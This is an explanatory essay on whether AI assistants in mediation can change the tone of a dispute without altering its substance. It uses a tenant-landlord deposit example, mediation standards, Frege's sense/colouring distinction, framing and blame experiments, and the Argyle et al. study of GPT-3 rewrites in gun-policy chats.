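# Can an AI assistant shape the tone of a dispute while staying neutral on its substance?

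## What is the difference between the process of a dispute and its substance?

In mediation, a third person with no power to impose a decision helps people talk and negotiate to settle a dispute. Mediators handle conflicts such as divorces, workplace grievances, consumer complaints and quarrels between neighbours. In the last few years, researchers and companies have begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work. Some tools suggest calmer wording before someone sends an angry message. Others talk to both sides as a mediator would, or write a statement that people who disagree might all accept. Many of the tools' designers want to change how people argue without deciding who is right.

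The process of a dispute is how people conduct it: the tone, the clarity, who speaks when, and whether each side feels heard. The substance is what the dispute is about: each side's claims, demands and reasons, and the conclusion or settlement they reach. An assistant has the process-only property if it influences the process and has no influence of its own on the substance.

Suppose a former tenant writes to the landlord: "You stole my deposit. You knew the boiler was broken and left us freezing for three weeks." The three weeks and the claim that the landlord knew are substance. If the tenant had typed the message in capitals, the capitals would be process. "Stole" and "freezing" are harder to classify, because "stole" is both an insult and an allegation of dishonesty, and "freezing" is both a complaint and a description. An assistant trying to soften the message will change those two words.

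### What mediators leave to the parties

Human mediators have worked with this distinction for decades and have written it into their professional rules. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution share one set of rules, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). The *Model Standards* describe a mediator as an impartial third party who helps people communicate and negotiate, and who promotes "voluntary decision making by the parties". The rules have no force of law unless a court or another regulator adopts them, though the *Model Standards* warn that people might view them as setting a standard of care.

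Standard I covers self-determination, meaning that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A mediator may not undermine it to raise the settlement rate. Standard II covers impartiality, or "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and a mediator who cannot stay impartial must withdraw. A mediator can be impartial and still undermine self-determination, for example by pressing a tenant and landlord equally hard to split the deposit evenly instead of letting them decide.

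The case for leaving the outcome to the parties rests largely on the mediator's lack of a judge's procedural safeguards. A judge hears evidence under fixed rules, gives reasons in public and can be overturned on appeal. A mediator usually works in private without these safeguards, so the settlement's legitimacy has to come from the parties' consent.

Standard I also gives the parties a say in the process of mediation, although the mediator may need to balance their wishes against the duty to keep the process fair and respectful. So an assistant that rewords people's messages without asking them would be hard to justify under these rules, even if it preserved every claim.

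Mediators have long disagreed about how far they may go into the substance of a dispute. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) proposed a grid for classifying what mediators do. The distinction that lasted is between facilitative and evaluative mediation. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk. In the deposit dispute, that might mean asking the landlord what the deductions were for and the tenant when the heating failed. An evaluative mediator assesses the case or proposes terms, for instance by telling the landlord that a court would probably order most of the deposit returned.

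Riskin meant the grid partly to help people choose a mediator. In *Mapping Mediation* (1998), Kovach and Love objected that evaluation by a neutral should not be called "mediation", though they granted that mixed processes can be useful. Riskin later reworked the grid around decision-making in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003).

The Model Standards do not fully settle the quarrel. They let a mediator give information that the mediator is qualified by training or experience to give, so long as this fits the other rules. They also let a mediator recommend that the parties seek a neutral evaluation, and they require the parties' consent before the mediator takes on an additional role in the same matter. An evaluative mediator can therefore be impartial in the sense of Standard II without being process-only, since telling the landlord about the likely court result need not come from favouritism.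 When the maker of an AI tool calls it "neutral", the word may mean only that the tool is impartial, not that it stays out of the substance.

Professional bodies have started to address AI directly. UMass Amherst (2026) announced that its National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution had issued guidance on AI for judges, attorneys, mediators and arbitrators. AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) drew on subcommittees for technology and for self-determination.

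### Three positions for an AI

Whether an AI should be neutral in a dispute depends on its role. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) presents a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, in which the AI sits in front of a party, beside it, behind it or between the parties. An AI in front bargains on someone's behalf and, like a lawyer, isn't expected to be neutral. The question of whether an AI affects only the process arises for a rewriting assistant, which sits beside one person and suggests new wording before a message is sent. It also arises for two kinds of AI that sit between the parties, the mediator, which speaks to both sides as a third party, and the drafter, which writes a joint text for them.

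*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early chat platform for small legal disputes with both a rewriting assistant and an AI mediator. It was built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When a party's message contains inflammatory words, or when the party asks for help, the tool offers a reworded version. The party can send it, edit it or send the original. The researchers instructed the model to "maintain the content" and make the message less confrontational.

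The published examples do not fully follow that instruction. In one, a person complains of having reported a water leak weeks ago, adds "you did nothing!" and threatens to go to court unless the other side fixes it. GPT-4's version keeps the leak and the earlier report, but it drops the accusation that the other side did nothing and replaces the ultimatum with a hope of finding a solution "before considering legal action". In another, a lender tells a friend that the friendship is over, but the rewrite begins its appeal with "As friends". In a third, the writer says they told a neighbour about an overhanging tree on 3 April. In the rewrite, the writer only noticed the tree on that date, which could matter a good deal if the two argue over when the neighbour was notified.

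Westermann and colleagues judged that GPT-4 appeared to keep the important elements of a message. They presented a few examples from a prototype, with no user study, and the model is now several generations old. The examples cannot give an error rate, but they show that a model told to keep the content can produce a fluent, polite message that leaves out an accusation.

The main danger with a rewriting assistant, then, is that it will lose or distort what the sender meant. The sender knows what the message was supposed to convey, so they are well placed to catch this. But they have to read the suggestion carefully, and accepting it takes only one click. The landlord receiving the message cannot check for changes, because they never see the first draft.

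An AI mediator has far more discretion, because it chooses which question to ask, which point to pick up and whether to suggest a compromise. The same platform could draft messages for a human mediator, under the instruction "Remain neutral, do not take the side of any party." In a dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the human mediator asked the model to get details of the camera's model, value and condition. The draft requested them, but it first told the seller that part of the responsibility lay in how the item had been packed. Westermann and colleagues noted that this sentence could be read as giving an opinion or taking a side. A human mediator could have deleted it, but in the platform's experimental autonomous mode such text goes straight to the parties. The researchers therefore wanted considerable further study before anyone deployed that mode.

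A newer paper, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), tested autonomous AI mediation in a role-play. People played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with a refund, two bad reviews and possible apologies at stake. Another AI played the buyer. In one condition, a small version of GPT-5 monitored the chat and rated from one to ten whether to step in. When the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. Its instructions were to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

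But the same instructions listed "unreasonable demands" among the reasons to intervene, and applying that rule requires judging whether a demand is reasonable. The AI also sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs than the human mediators, who were novices from a crowd-work site. A trade-off can leave both sides better off, and the mediators in this study could see each side's priorities, but suggesting one still means proposing terms for the settlement.

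Whoever drafts a joint text cannot stay out of the substance, because the text is what the parties are being asked to agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground in small groups. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then generates a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, a voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning statement goes back to the group. Members write criticisms of it, and the system produces revised statements by the same method.

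In the paper's experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than those of human mediators, and groups ended less divided than before. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more than their proportional share. Whether that counts as bias depends on how much weight one thinks a joint statement should give a minority, and Tessler and colleagues treat the voting rule as something designers can set. An earlier version of the system let its builders choose between a rule that weighed all members equally and one that considered only the most dissenting member. That choice shapes the text. Group members can reject a sentence they dislike, but it is harder for them to notice which other compromises they were never offered.

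### Two ways to reword the tenant's message

The tenant's message to the landlord shows what is at stake in the most modest of these positions. Here are two rewrites an assistant might offer.

Rewrite A: "You kept my deposit and I believe you had no right to. You knew the boiler was broken and left us without heating for three weeks."

Rewrite B: "I feel frustrated about the deposit and the heating problems we had."

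| In the original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation of theft ("You stole") | Weaker: the landlord kept the money, in the tenant's belief wrongly | Lost |
| The landlord's knowledge ("You knew") | Kept word for word | Lost |
| Duration ("three weeks") | Kept | Lost |
| Claim to the money ("my deposit") | Kept, and more explicit: "you had no right to" | Lost: "my deposit" has become "the deposit" |
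| Hardship ("freezing") | Weaker: "without heating" | Mostly lost: "heating problems" |

A landlord who receives Rewrite A has two questions to answer: whether they knew about the boiler, and what entitles them to the money. Rewrite B contains no request, so "I'm sorry you feel that way" would be a complete reply. It also attributes to the tenant a feeling the tenant never reported.

Rewrite A is much better, but it changes more than the tone. "Stole" alleges dishonesty, while "kept" with "no right to" is compatible with an honest mistake about the lease. The change loses nothing important if the tenant only meant to sound angry. But if the tenant has reason to think the landlord spent the deposit and is lying about it, Rewrite A has removed the most serious allegation in the message. An assistant can't tell which is true from the two sentences alone, so it would have to ask.

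### Four readings of "process-only"

People who want an assistant to stay out of the substance may be asking for quite different things.

1. The assistant states no opinion. It never tells anyone who is right or what the settlement should be.
2. Its rewrites keep the content. The new message makes the same claims, demands and accusations as the old one, with the same force.
3. It treats both sides alike. Had the tenant and the landlord swapped places, each would have received the treatment that the other got.
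4. It does not alter the conclusions people reach. They end up believing and agreeing to what they would have believed and agreed to without it.

Anyone can check for stated opinions by reading the assistant's output, and for changes in content by comparing the two versions of a message. Checking for equal treatment requires comparing how the assistant treated each party. The effect on conclusions is the hardest to establish, because that requires knowing how the dispute would have gone without the assistant.

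The landlord might then reply, "You wrecked the kitchen and you never told me about the boiler." An assistant that has already turned the tenant's message into Rewrite B gives the landlord's message the same treatment: "I feel disappointed about the kitchen and about how we communicated." The assistant has stated no opinion and has blurred both messages equally, but it has removed the substance of both, including the factual disagreement the two people most need to settle, whether the landlord knew about the boiler. The result probably favors the landlord, who is holding the money and will keep it if the exchange ends with both sides only expressing regret.

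Equal treatment is also ambiguous, because it can mean applying the same rule to both parties or affecting them equally. Suppose the assistant offers help only when a message contains an insult, as Westermann and colleagues' prototype did with its list of inflammatory words. The tenant swears and gets a suggestion. The landlord writes, "The deposit is forfeit and I consider the matter closed," and gets none. The same rule applies to both, but only the tenant's message is softened.

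Even a rewrite that kept every claim at full force could fail the fourth reading. Suppose a landlord who would have angrily deleted the original message reads a calmer version to the end, sees the point about the boiler and returns half the deposit. The assistant expressed no view and removed nothing, but its rewrite changed the outcome. Most people would be glad of that, which is some reason to doubt that they want a neutral assistant to follow the fourth reading strictly. But the same reading also rules out softening the tone in a way that leads a tenant who was owed the whole deposit to settle for half after a week of unusually pleasant messages.

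## Can wording change while the content stays the same?

A rewriting assistant can only do its job if it can remove some words from a message without removing any of the content. The classic argument that this is possible comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, in *Sense and Reference* (1948), the English translation of an 1892 essay. Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, from the sentence's colouring, the feelings and associations its wording evokes in the listener.

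The best-known example comes from a manuscript on logic that Frege wrote a few years later, in which he compares "This dog howled all night" with "This cur howled all night". "Cur" is a contemptuous word for a dog, but a neighbour who uses it says nothing false as long as the dog did howl. Frege concluded that the two sentences express the same thought and differ only in colouring.

That suggests testing a rewrite by looking for a situation in which one version would be true and the other false. If there isn't one, only the colouring has changed. Taking a message out of capital letters passes easily. Changing "My idiot landlord kept my deposit" to "My landlord kept my deposit" more or less passes too, because the truth of both depends on whether the landlord kept the deposit.

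Frege anticipated the objection that a speaker who says "cur" also seems to tell us that they look down on the dog. He replied that someone could use the word without feeling contempt, and their sentence would still be true if the dog howled. The contempt therefore can't be part of the thought, and belongs with the things that speakers lead others to believe without expressing them. This preserves the distinction but doesn't help much with neutrality, since a landlord can react to what a message leads them to believe as well as to what it states.

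Colouring causes more trouble when one person reports another's words, which mediators do all the time. Frege held that a report of what someone thinks stays true if we replace a word in it with another that has the same sense. But "Anna believes that dogs are adorable" and "Anna believes that curs are adorable" don't seem to report the same belief. Similarly, if a tenant says her landlord "pocketed" the deposit and the mediator tells the landlord "She says you kept the deposit", the facts about the money may be the same, but the mediator's report of what she said is less accurate.

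### Words that describe and judge at once

"Cur" is an easy case because English has a neutral word, "dog", for the same animals. "Cruel" has no neutral equivalent. "Causing suffering" is too broad, since it also covers a vet giving an injection. "Causing suffering without good reason" is closer, but it still requires a judgement about which reasons are good.

Philosophers call words like "cruel" "thick". Some think that every thick word can, at least in principle, be split into a neutral description and an attitude towards it. Others, including John McDowell, doubt this, arguing that a person with no grasp of the attitude couldn't tell which new cases the word applies to. On either view, an assistant that deletes "cruel" from "It was cruel to leave a baby in a cold flat" removes an accusation that the landlord was indifferent to the child.

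"Stole" makes a more definite factual claim. Under English law, theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Changing "stole" to "kept" therefore fails Frege's test, because "kept" leaves room for an honest mistake. The change also replaces an accusation the landlord would deny with a statement the landlord could accept.

Hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps" are harder to classify. "The boiler was broken" is false if the boiler worked, but "I think the boiler was broken" is true as long as the tenant thinks so. The landlord can therefore agree with the hedged sentence without conceding that the boiler was broken. But people also hedge to be polite. Someone who says "I think you're standing on my foot" has no doubt about it. "I think" can therefore affect the content or only the tone, depending on how the reader takes it, and a short message gives the landlord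 little help in deciding which is meant. If an assistant adds "I think" to make a message friendlier, a tenant who has dated photographs of the broken boiler could seem unsure that it was broken.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

Even when two versions of a sentence can't differ in truth, a listener may learn something from hearing one instead of the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006) made this precise in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. They are information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision at hand from the speaker's choice between them.

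"The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" are logically equivalent. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested whether people treat them as equally informative. Participants read that Mary left a glass on a table and returned to find that its contents had changed. They then read her description of the glass and said whether they thought it had been full or empty before. The table gives the share who answered "full".

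| Water now in the glass | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 35% | 94% |
| Half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

The gap in the last row fell just short of statistical significance, but the other two are large. To explain the gaps, McKenzie and Nelson proposed that speakers tend to mention whichever quantity has gone up from a reference point, here the earlier state of the glass. Listeners know this habit, even if they couldn't describe it, and use it to infer from the wording which quantity has gone up.

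The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Here it is with made-up numbers. Before Mary speaks, the listener gives a probability of 0.5 that the glass was full earlier. People say "half empty" 70% of the time if the glass used to be full, and 30% of the time if it used to be empty. When Mary says "half empty", the listener's belief that it was full becomes

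(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

If Mary says "half full", the same calculation gives 0.3. If speakers chose between the two phrases by tossing a coin, the answer would stay at 0.5. The information comes entirely from the link between what speakers know and which words they choose. Any such link leaks some information, and a listener who takes account of it is reasoning well.

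Speakers do choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, some towards the colour with one side and the rest towards the colour with five. Three blacks in six rolls is a lot for a die with one black side but few for a die with five. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with five.

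They also tested listeners without asking them to draw any inference. Participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one, and then had to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those who heard "half-empty" more often chose the glass that had started out full. Their answers to follow-up questions showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

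A choice of words can also reveal what the speaker wants, which matters more in a dispute. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 and let 400 die, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Participants said which they preferred, then described both to a committee that would decide, though nobody had asked them to persuade it. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie present the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a mediator who privately favours a settlement could reveal that preference by describing the offer as "getting half the deposit back" when "giving up half the deposit" would be just as accurate.

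A sentence that says two groups are equal can also suggest that one is better. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a short report of research finding that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who did not later name these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did, the gap was smaller, with 51% choosing boys after the first version and 29% after the second.

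People who scored higher on a separate test of picking up such implications were more likely to be swayed, and this held in a further experiment with groups not stereotyped as good or bad at maths. A mediator who tells a tenant "Your landlord's account is just as credible as yours" therefore makes the tenant's account the standard, probably without meaning to.

Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses pairs like "half full" and "half empty" to examine where a sentence's meaning ends and what a speaker conveys by using it begins. That distinction bears on whether leaked information counts as part of a message's content. For an assistant that is supposed to stay out of the substance, I would give less weight to where philosophers draw the line than to whether the wording would change the other side's decision.

 

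Leakage works differently when software chooses the words. An assistant might always change "half empty" to "half full" because it sounds more positive. With the made-up numbers above, a listener who thinks Mary chose the phrase will put the chance that the glass had been full at 0.3, even when it had been. A listener who knows about the assistant will stay at 0.5. That listener isn't misled but loses a clue that Mary's own words would have given. Telling the landlord that an AI softened the tenant's message would therefore prevent some false impressions, such as that the tenant isn't very upset, but it would not tell the landlord how upset the tenant is.

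### Taking the blame out of a sentence

Mediators often use reframing, which means rewording a message to change how the listener receives it while keeping its point. A common technique is to take the accused person out of the sentence. A tenant's "You left us freezing for three weeks" becomes "The flat had no heating for three weeks", so the landlord no longer has to defend themselves before discussing the heating.

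In *How much for a transitive?* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky tested how a similar change affects people's judgements. They gave each of 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire involving a Mrs Smith. In the agentive version, which makes a person the subject of the verb, "she toppled the candle" and set the tablecloth alight. In the non-agentive version, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. The nouns, verbs and adjectives were otherwise the same.

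Readers of the agentive account blamed Mrs Smith more (4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 in the other group). They also said she should pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, an average of $935 compared with $689.

A second study, with 179 students, tested whether wording affects damages only by changing how much people blame Mrs Smith. Each participant learned that an independent panel had already rated her blame as low, middling or high. The agentive account still raised the damages, from $578 to $731. The panel's rating had a much larger effect, with participants awarding $426 on average when it was low and $974 when it was high. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) remark that people are readily drawn to "fantastical stories" about the manipulative power of language, and this comparison helps to avoid overstating the effect of wording.

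Fausey and Boroditsky tested whether wording still affects blame when people have other information about an event. They used the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, an event that almost everyone knew about. Some of the 589 online participants only read about it, while others also watched the video, before or after reading. Readers of the agentive account, which said that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", assigned him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among readers of the non-agentive account. Watching the video made no detectable difference to the size of this effect.

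The effect of wording on blame has replicated fairly well, but in few studies. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković and colleagues, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies in English and Croatian. The findings held in English but were mixed in Croatian, according to FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. A conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), also found that the wording affected blame and liability. Since the Croatian results were less clear, an assistant's rewording may not have the same effect in every language.

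Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the experimental results but can't establish cause. Fausey and Boroditsky found that in the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913, 76% of cases containing "broke it" ended in guilty verdicts, compared with 70% of those containing "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the figures were 77% and 57%. As they point out, witnesses may have used agentive language more often when the defendant was guilty. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, examined more than 22,000 accounts of fraught situations on a forum where readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers judged to be in the wrong differed from the others in how often they presented themselves as acting or being acted upon, but they had presumably also behaved differently.

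One would expect that ambiguity if agentive wording conveys how the speaker interpreted the event. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* describes a study in which people watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs. So a listener who hears "she toppled the candle" has some reason to suspect that the speaker thought it was more than bad luck.

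The fire results also have a simpler explanation. "She toppled the candle" means that Mrs Smith caused the candle to fall. "The candle toppled" leaves the cause unstated, although most readers can work it out from the rest of the story. The two sentences fail Frege's test, so part of the apparent effect of tone may come from leaving out a claim.

The same is true of the tenant's message. If the landlord had sent an engineer every day, "The flat had no heating for three weeks" would still be true, but "You left us freezing" would be unfair and arguably false. A mediator who replaces the second sentence with the first loses little if the landlord already accepts responsibility. But if the two are arguing about responsibility, the mediator has removed the tenant's side of the argument.

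The experiments can't show how the landlord would respond, because the participants were outsiders judging a stranger, while the landlord knows what was done about the boiler and has money at stake. The results apply more directly to someone who comes to the dispute later and knows it mainly from the messages, such as an adjudicator or an AI drafting a settlement. Fausey and Boroditsky cite a similar problem with translation in a Californian court case, where a Spanish-speaking defendant used a phrase meaning roughly "it happened to me that she fell" and the court heard it in English as "I dropped her."

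### The same facts, or different ones?

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, which presents the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which gives prominence to different facts. Calling minced beef "75% lean" instead of "25% fat" is equivalence framing. Opening a summary of the deposit dispute with the damaged kitchen and leaving the boiler until the end is emphasis framing. A summary that opened with the boiler and one that opened with the kitchen could both be accurate throughout and still leave readers with different ideas of what the dispute is about.

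A rewriting assistant told to keep the content attempts equivalence framing, but it will often do some emphasis framing as well. GPT-4 did so when it dropped "you did nothing!" from the complaint about a water leak. The rewrite that turned the tenant's message into frustration about "heating problems" went further. Even an assistant that keeps every sentence can shift the emphasis by opening with thanks and moving the complaint to the end.

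The milder rewrite, which replaces "stole" with "kept", covers the same events but makes a weaker claim about them, so it doesn't fit neatly under either heading. This is probably the most common result of softening an accusation, and the sender can easily miss it because every topic they raised is still there.

### Which changes of tone are nearly free of content?

Whether an edit is safe depends on what the reader could have learned from the words it removes. The table applies this to some typical edits.

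| Edit | Example | What the reader may no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Removing capitals and exclamation marks | "THREE WEEKS!!!" becomes "three weeks" | How angry the sender is |
| Dropping an insult that alleges nothing specific | "Fix the boiler, you idiot" becomes "Fix the boiler" | The sender's anger or contempt |
| Dropping an insult that makes an allegation | "You crook, you kept my deposit" becomes "You kept my deposit" | That the sender alleges dishonesty |
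| Adding a hedge | "You knew" becomes "I think you knew" | How sure the sender is |
| Removing the person responsible | "You left us without heating" becomes "The flat had no heating" | Whom the sender holds responsible |
| Softening a threat | "I'll go to court on Monday" becomes "I hope we can avoid court" | The deadline, and the intention to sue |

The edits in the first two rows come closest to changing only the tone, since they keep every claim and demand. They can still remove information relevant to the landlord's decision, because a furious tenant may be more likely to sue. An assistant could preserve that information by suggesting "I am very angry about this" as a replacement, provided the tenant confirms that it is true. The remaining edits all affect a claim or a demand, and an assistant shouldn't make them without telling the sender what would change.

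Adding courtesy is often safer than taking accusations out, but some courteous phrases can suggest what the tenant intends. "I'd like to sort this out between us" suggests that the tenant would rather settle than go to court, which the landlord could use in bargaining. The landlord learns almost nothing from "Dear" or "please", because a tenant who is about to sue is about as likely to write them as one who is ready to give up.

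## What happened to people's opinions when AI worked on the tone of their arguments?

If a small change of wording can alter how much blame readers assign, an AI that rewords one side's messages might also change what the other side believes. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this question, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. In October 2022, they had 1,574 Americans chat online in pairs about gun laws. One person in each pair wanted stricter laws, and the other thought the laws were about right or too strict.

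In two-thirds of the pairs, one person had a rewriting assistant built on GPT-3. It was randomly assigned to either the supporter or the opponent of stricter laws. On every other turn, the assistant held back that person's first message of more than four words and offered three alternatives, whatever the tone of the original. One restated the partner's point before making the sender's own, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third just made the message more polite. The sender could choose one, edit it or send the original.

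People accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time (1,798 out of 2,742). *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study with a long technical appendix, reports only nine edits to rewordings in the whole experiment. Senders seem to have chosen between versions without correcting them. Everyone was told in the consent form that some people might receive suggestions, but not that an AI would write them.

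### Did the assistant change only the tone?

The researchers told GPT-3 to keep the intent of each message and add no information, and they gave it examples to copy. In one example, a gun owner's message opens with "You communist!" and goes on to describe feeling safer with a gun. The polite version drops only those two words, so it changes little besides the tone.

Argyle and colleagues checked the tone of the real messages by using software that detects markers of politeness to compare the originals with the accepted rewordings. The rewordings had more positive words, more agreement and more acknowledgement of the other person. The earlier version of the paper analysed 19 markers and found that hedging rose the most. Hedging is part of what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, language that signals willingness to engage with an opposing view, but it can also make a sender sound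 less sure of a fact.

To check whether rewording changed the messages' content, the researchers used a program to convert each message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They sorted the messages into clusters, and GPT-4 gave each cluster a topic label, such as "Self-defense and protection" or "Stricter gun laws". The distribution of 871 messages across these topics was almost identical before and after rewording (χ² = 0.150, p = 1.00).

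That is good evidence that the assistant didn't steer people away from gun policy or towards a particular part of it, but weak evidence that each message kept its claims. A message could change from "Ban these rifles now" to "I wonder whether we should look at these rifles" and stay on the same topic. The test also compares totals, so two messages could swap topics without affecting the result.

Some of the published examples changed the content of the message. One participant wrote, "Not true. We still check backgrounds", and GPT-3 offered "Actually, I think that our background checks are pretty thorough." The participant had claimed only that the checks happen, not that they are good. Another participant argued that mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun. GPT-3's rewording had the participant "agree that we don't want mentally unstable people to have guns" and changed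 the original claim into one about mentally stable people. A few examples can't show how often such errors occurred, but they mean that the experiment tested a change of tone mixed with some accidental changes of substance.

### How the chats improved

After the chat, participants answered questions about its quality, such as whether they "felt heard and understood". Other questions measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to let political opponents express and defend their views as one would want to be allowed to.

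The partners of assisted people benefited most. When the assistant stepped in at least once, they rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than partners in chats without an assistant, and their democratic reciprocity was 2.5 points higher. In full-length chats, where it stepped in at least four times, their reciprocity rose by about 6 points. The people using the assistant did not report significantly better conversations. This makes sense, because nobody was helping their partners acknowledge them. Their democratic reciprocity still rose by a similar amount.

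The earlier version of the study gives average ratings of conversation quality from 0 to 1, using a slightly longer set of questions:

| Chats included | No assistant | Person with the assistant | Partner of that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Long enough for one suggestion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Long enough for four suggestions | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Ratings rise with chat length even without an assistant, presumably because people leave chats they dislike, so a fair comparison has to be between people whose chats lasted equally long. This assumes that the assistant did not affect who stayed, and the researchers found no sign that it did. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length.

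Nearly three months later, 80% of the participants answered the questions again, and Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that the improvement or any other effect had lasted.

### Why "no attitude change" is hard to interpret

Participants answered the same questions about gun policy, such as banning assault-style weapons and carrying concealed guns, before and after the chat. Their answers moved a little on average. As the researchers had predicted, they found no evidence that answers moved more in assisted chats than in the others, either for the person with the assistant or for the partner. They called this "reassuring" because it suggested that an AI could improve a conversation without manipulating anyone's views.

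The article describes this result in words and leaves the figures to its appendix, so the main text doesn't show how large an effect the data rule out, but the sample sizes give a rough idea. Each comparison had about 520 people per group, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.12 standard deviations either side of the estimated difference. A real shift of 0.1 standard deviations would have been missed more than half the time. For the full-length chats, with about 230 people per group, the interval extends about 0.18 standard deviations each way. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would have supported a firmer conclusion than the absence of a significant difference.

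The way the researchers measured change matters as well. The earlier version of the study defines it as

change = |score before − score after|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the movement counts, not its direction. If the assistant had moved half the participants towards stricter laws and the other half equally far towards looser ones, an ordinary average would show no change, but this measure would show a large one.

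The measure can also fail in the opposite way, by showing no effect when an assistant has pushed everyone in the same direction. Suppose that in chats without an assistant, half the people move 0.05 towards stricter laws and half move 0.05 towards looser ones. In chats with an assistant, everyone moves 0.05 towards stricter laws. The average size of the change is 0.05 in both groups, so the measure would show no difference. This failure is more worrying for an assistant that is supposed not to take sides.

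A sharper test would measure whether the partner moved towards the position of the person with the assistant. The study is well suited to this, because the researchers chose at random which side got the assistant and have made their anonymised data public. Some indirect evidence suggests that the assistant didn't make people more persuasive. Participants rated how far they had changed their partner's views, and the average was 0.36 out of 1 both for those using the assistant and for those in chats without one, though people may be poor judges of this.

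Even a precise finding of no effect would apply mainly to disputes like the one over gun laws, on which many Americans have held views for years. If a whole conversation with an opponent barely moves those views, rewording a few of the messages is unlikely to move them further. A landlord may have no fixed opinion about how much of a deposit to return, and so might be easier to influence.

The participants also didn't have to reach an agreement. They could have a pleasant chat and leave with their opinions unchanged, whereas a tenant and a landlord disputing a deposit have to agree on a sum or go to court. If the tenant settled for half the deposit while still believing that the landlord owed all of it, a survey of attitudes would not show that concession.

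Argyle and colleagues also didn't test what happens when both people have an assistant, or when the same two people argue for weeks. They used GPT-3, which is far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about mentally stable people, but it might also write more convincing messages, so it is hard to guess which way its effect on opinions would differ.

### Later experiments on tone

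Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used a language model to write different versions of political messages, rather than to assist people in a conversation, and asked members of the American and British public to reply. The versions varied in tone, quality of justification, willingness to compromise and partisanship.

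All of these except partisanship affected the quality of the replies. Together, the other three made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and left people considerably more open to other viewpoints. The researchers found no evidence that political attitudes changed. This result extends the earlier finding to a second country and to issues besides gun laws. Giving better reasons and offering to compromise are changes of substance, so this isn't a pure test of tone. That makes it somewhat more surprising that attitudes didn't seem to change, although reading a message takes even less time than a chat.

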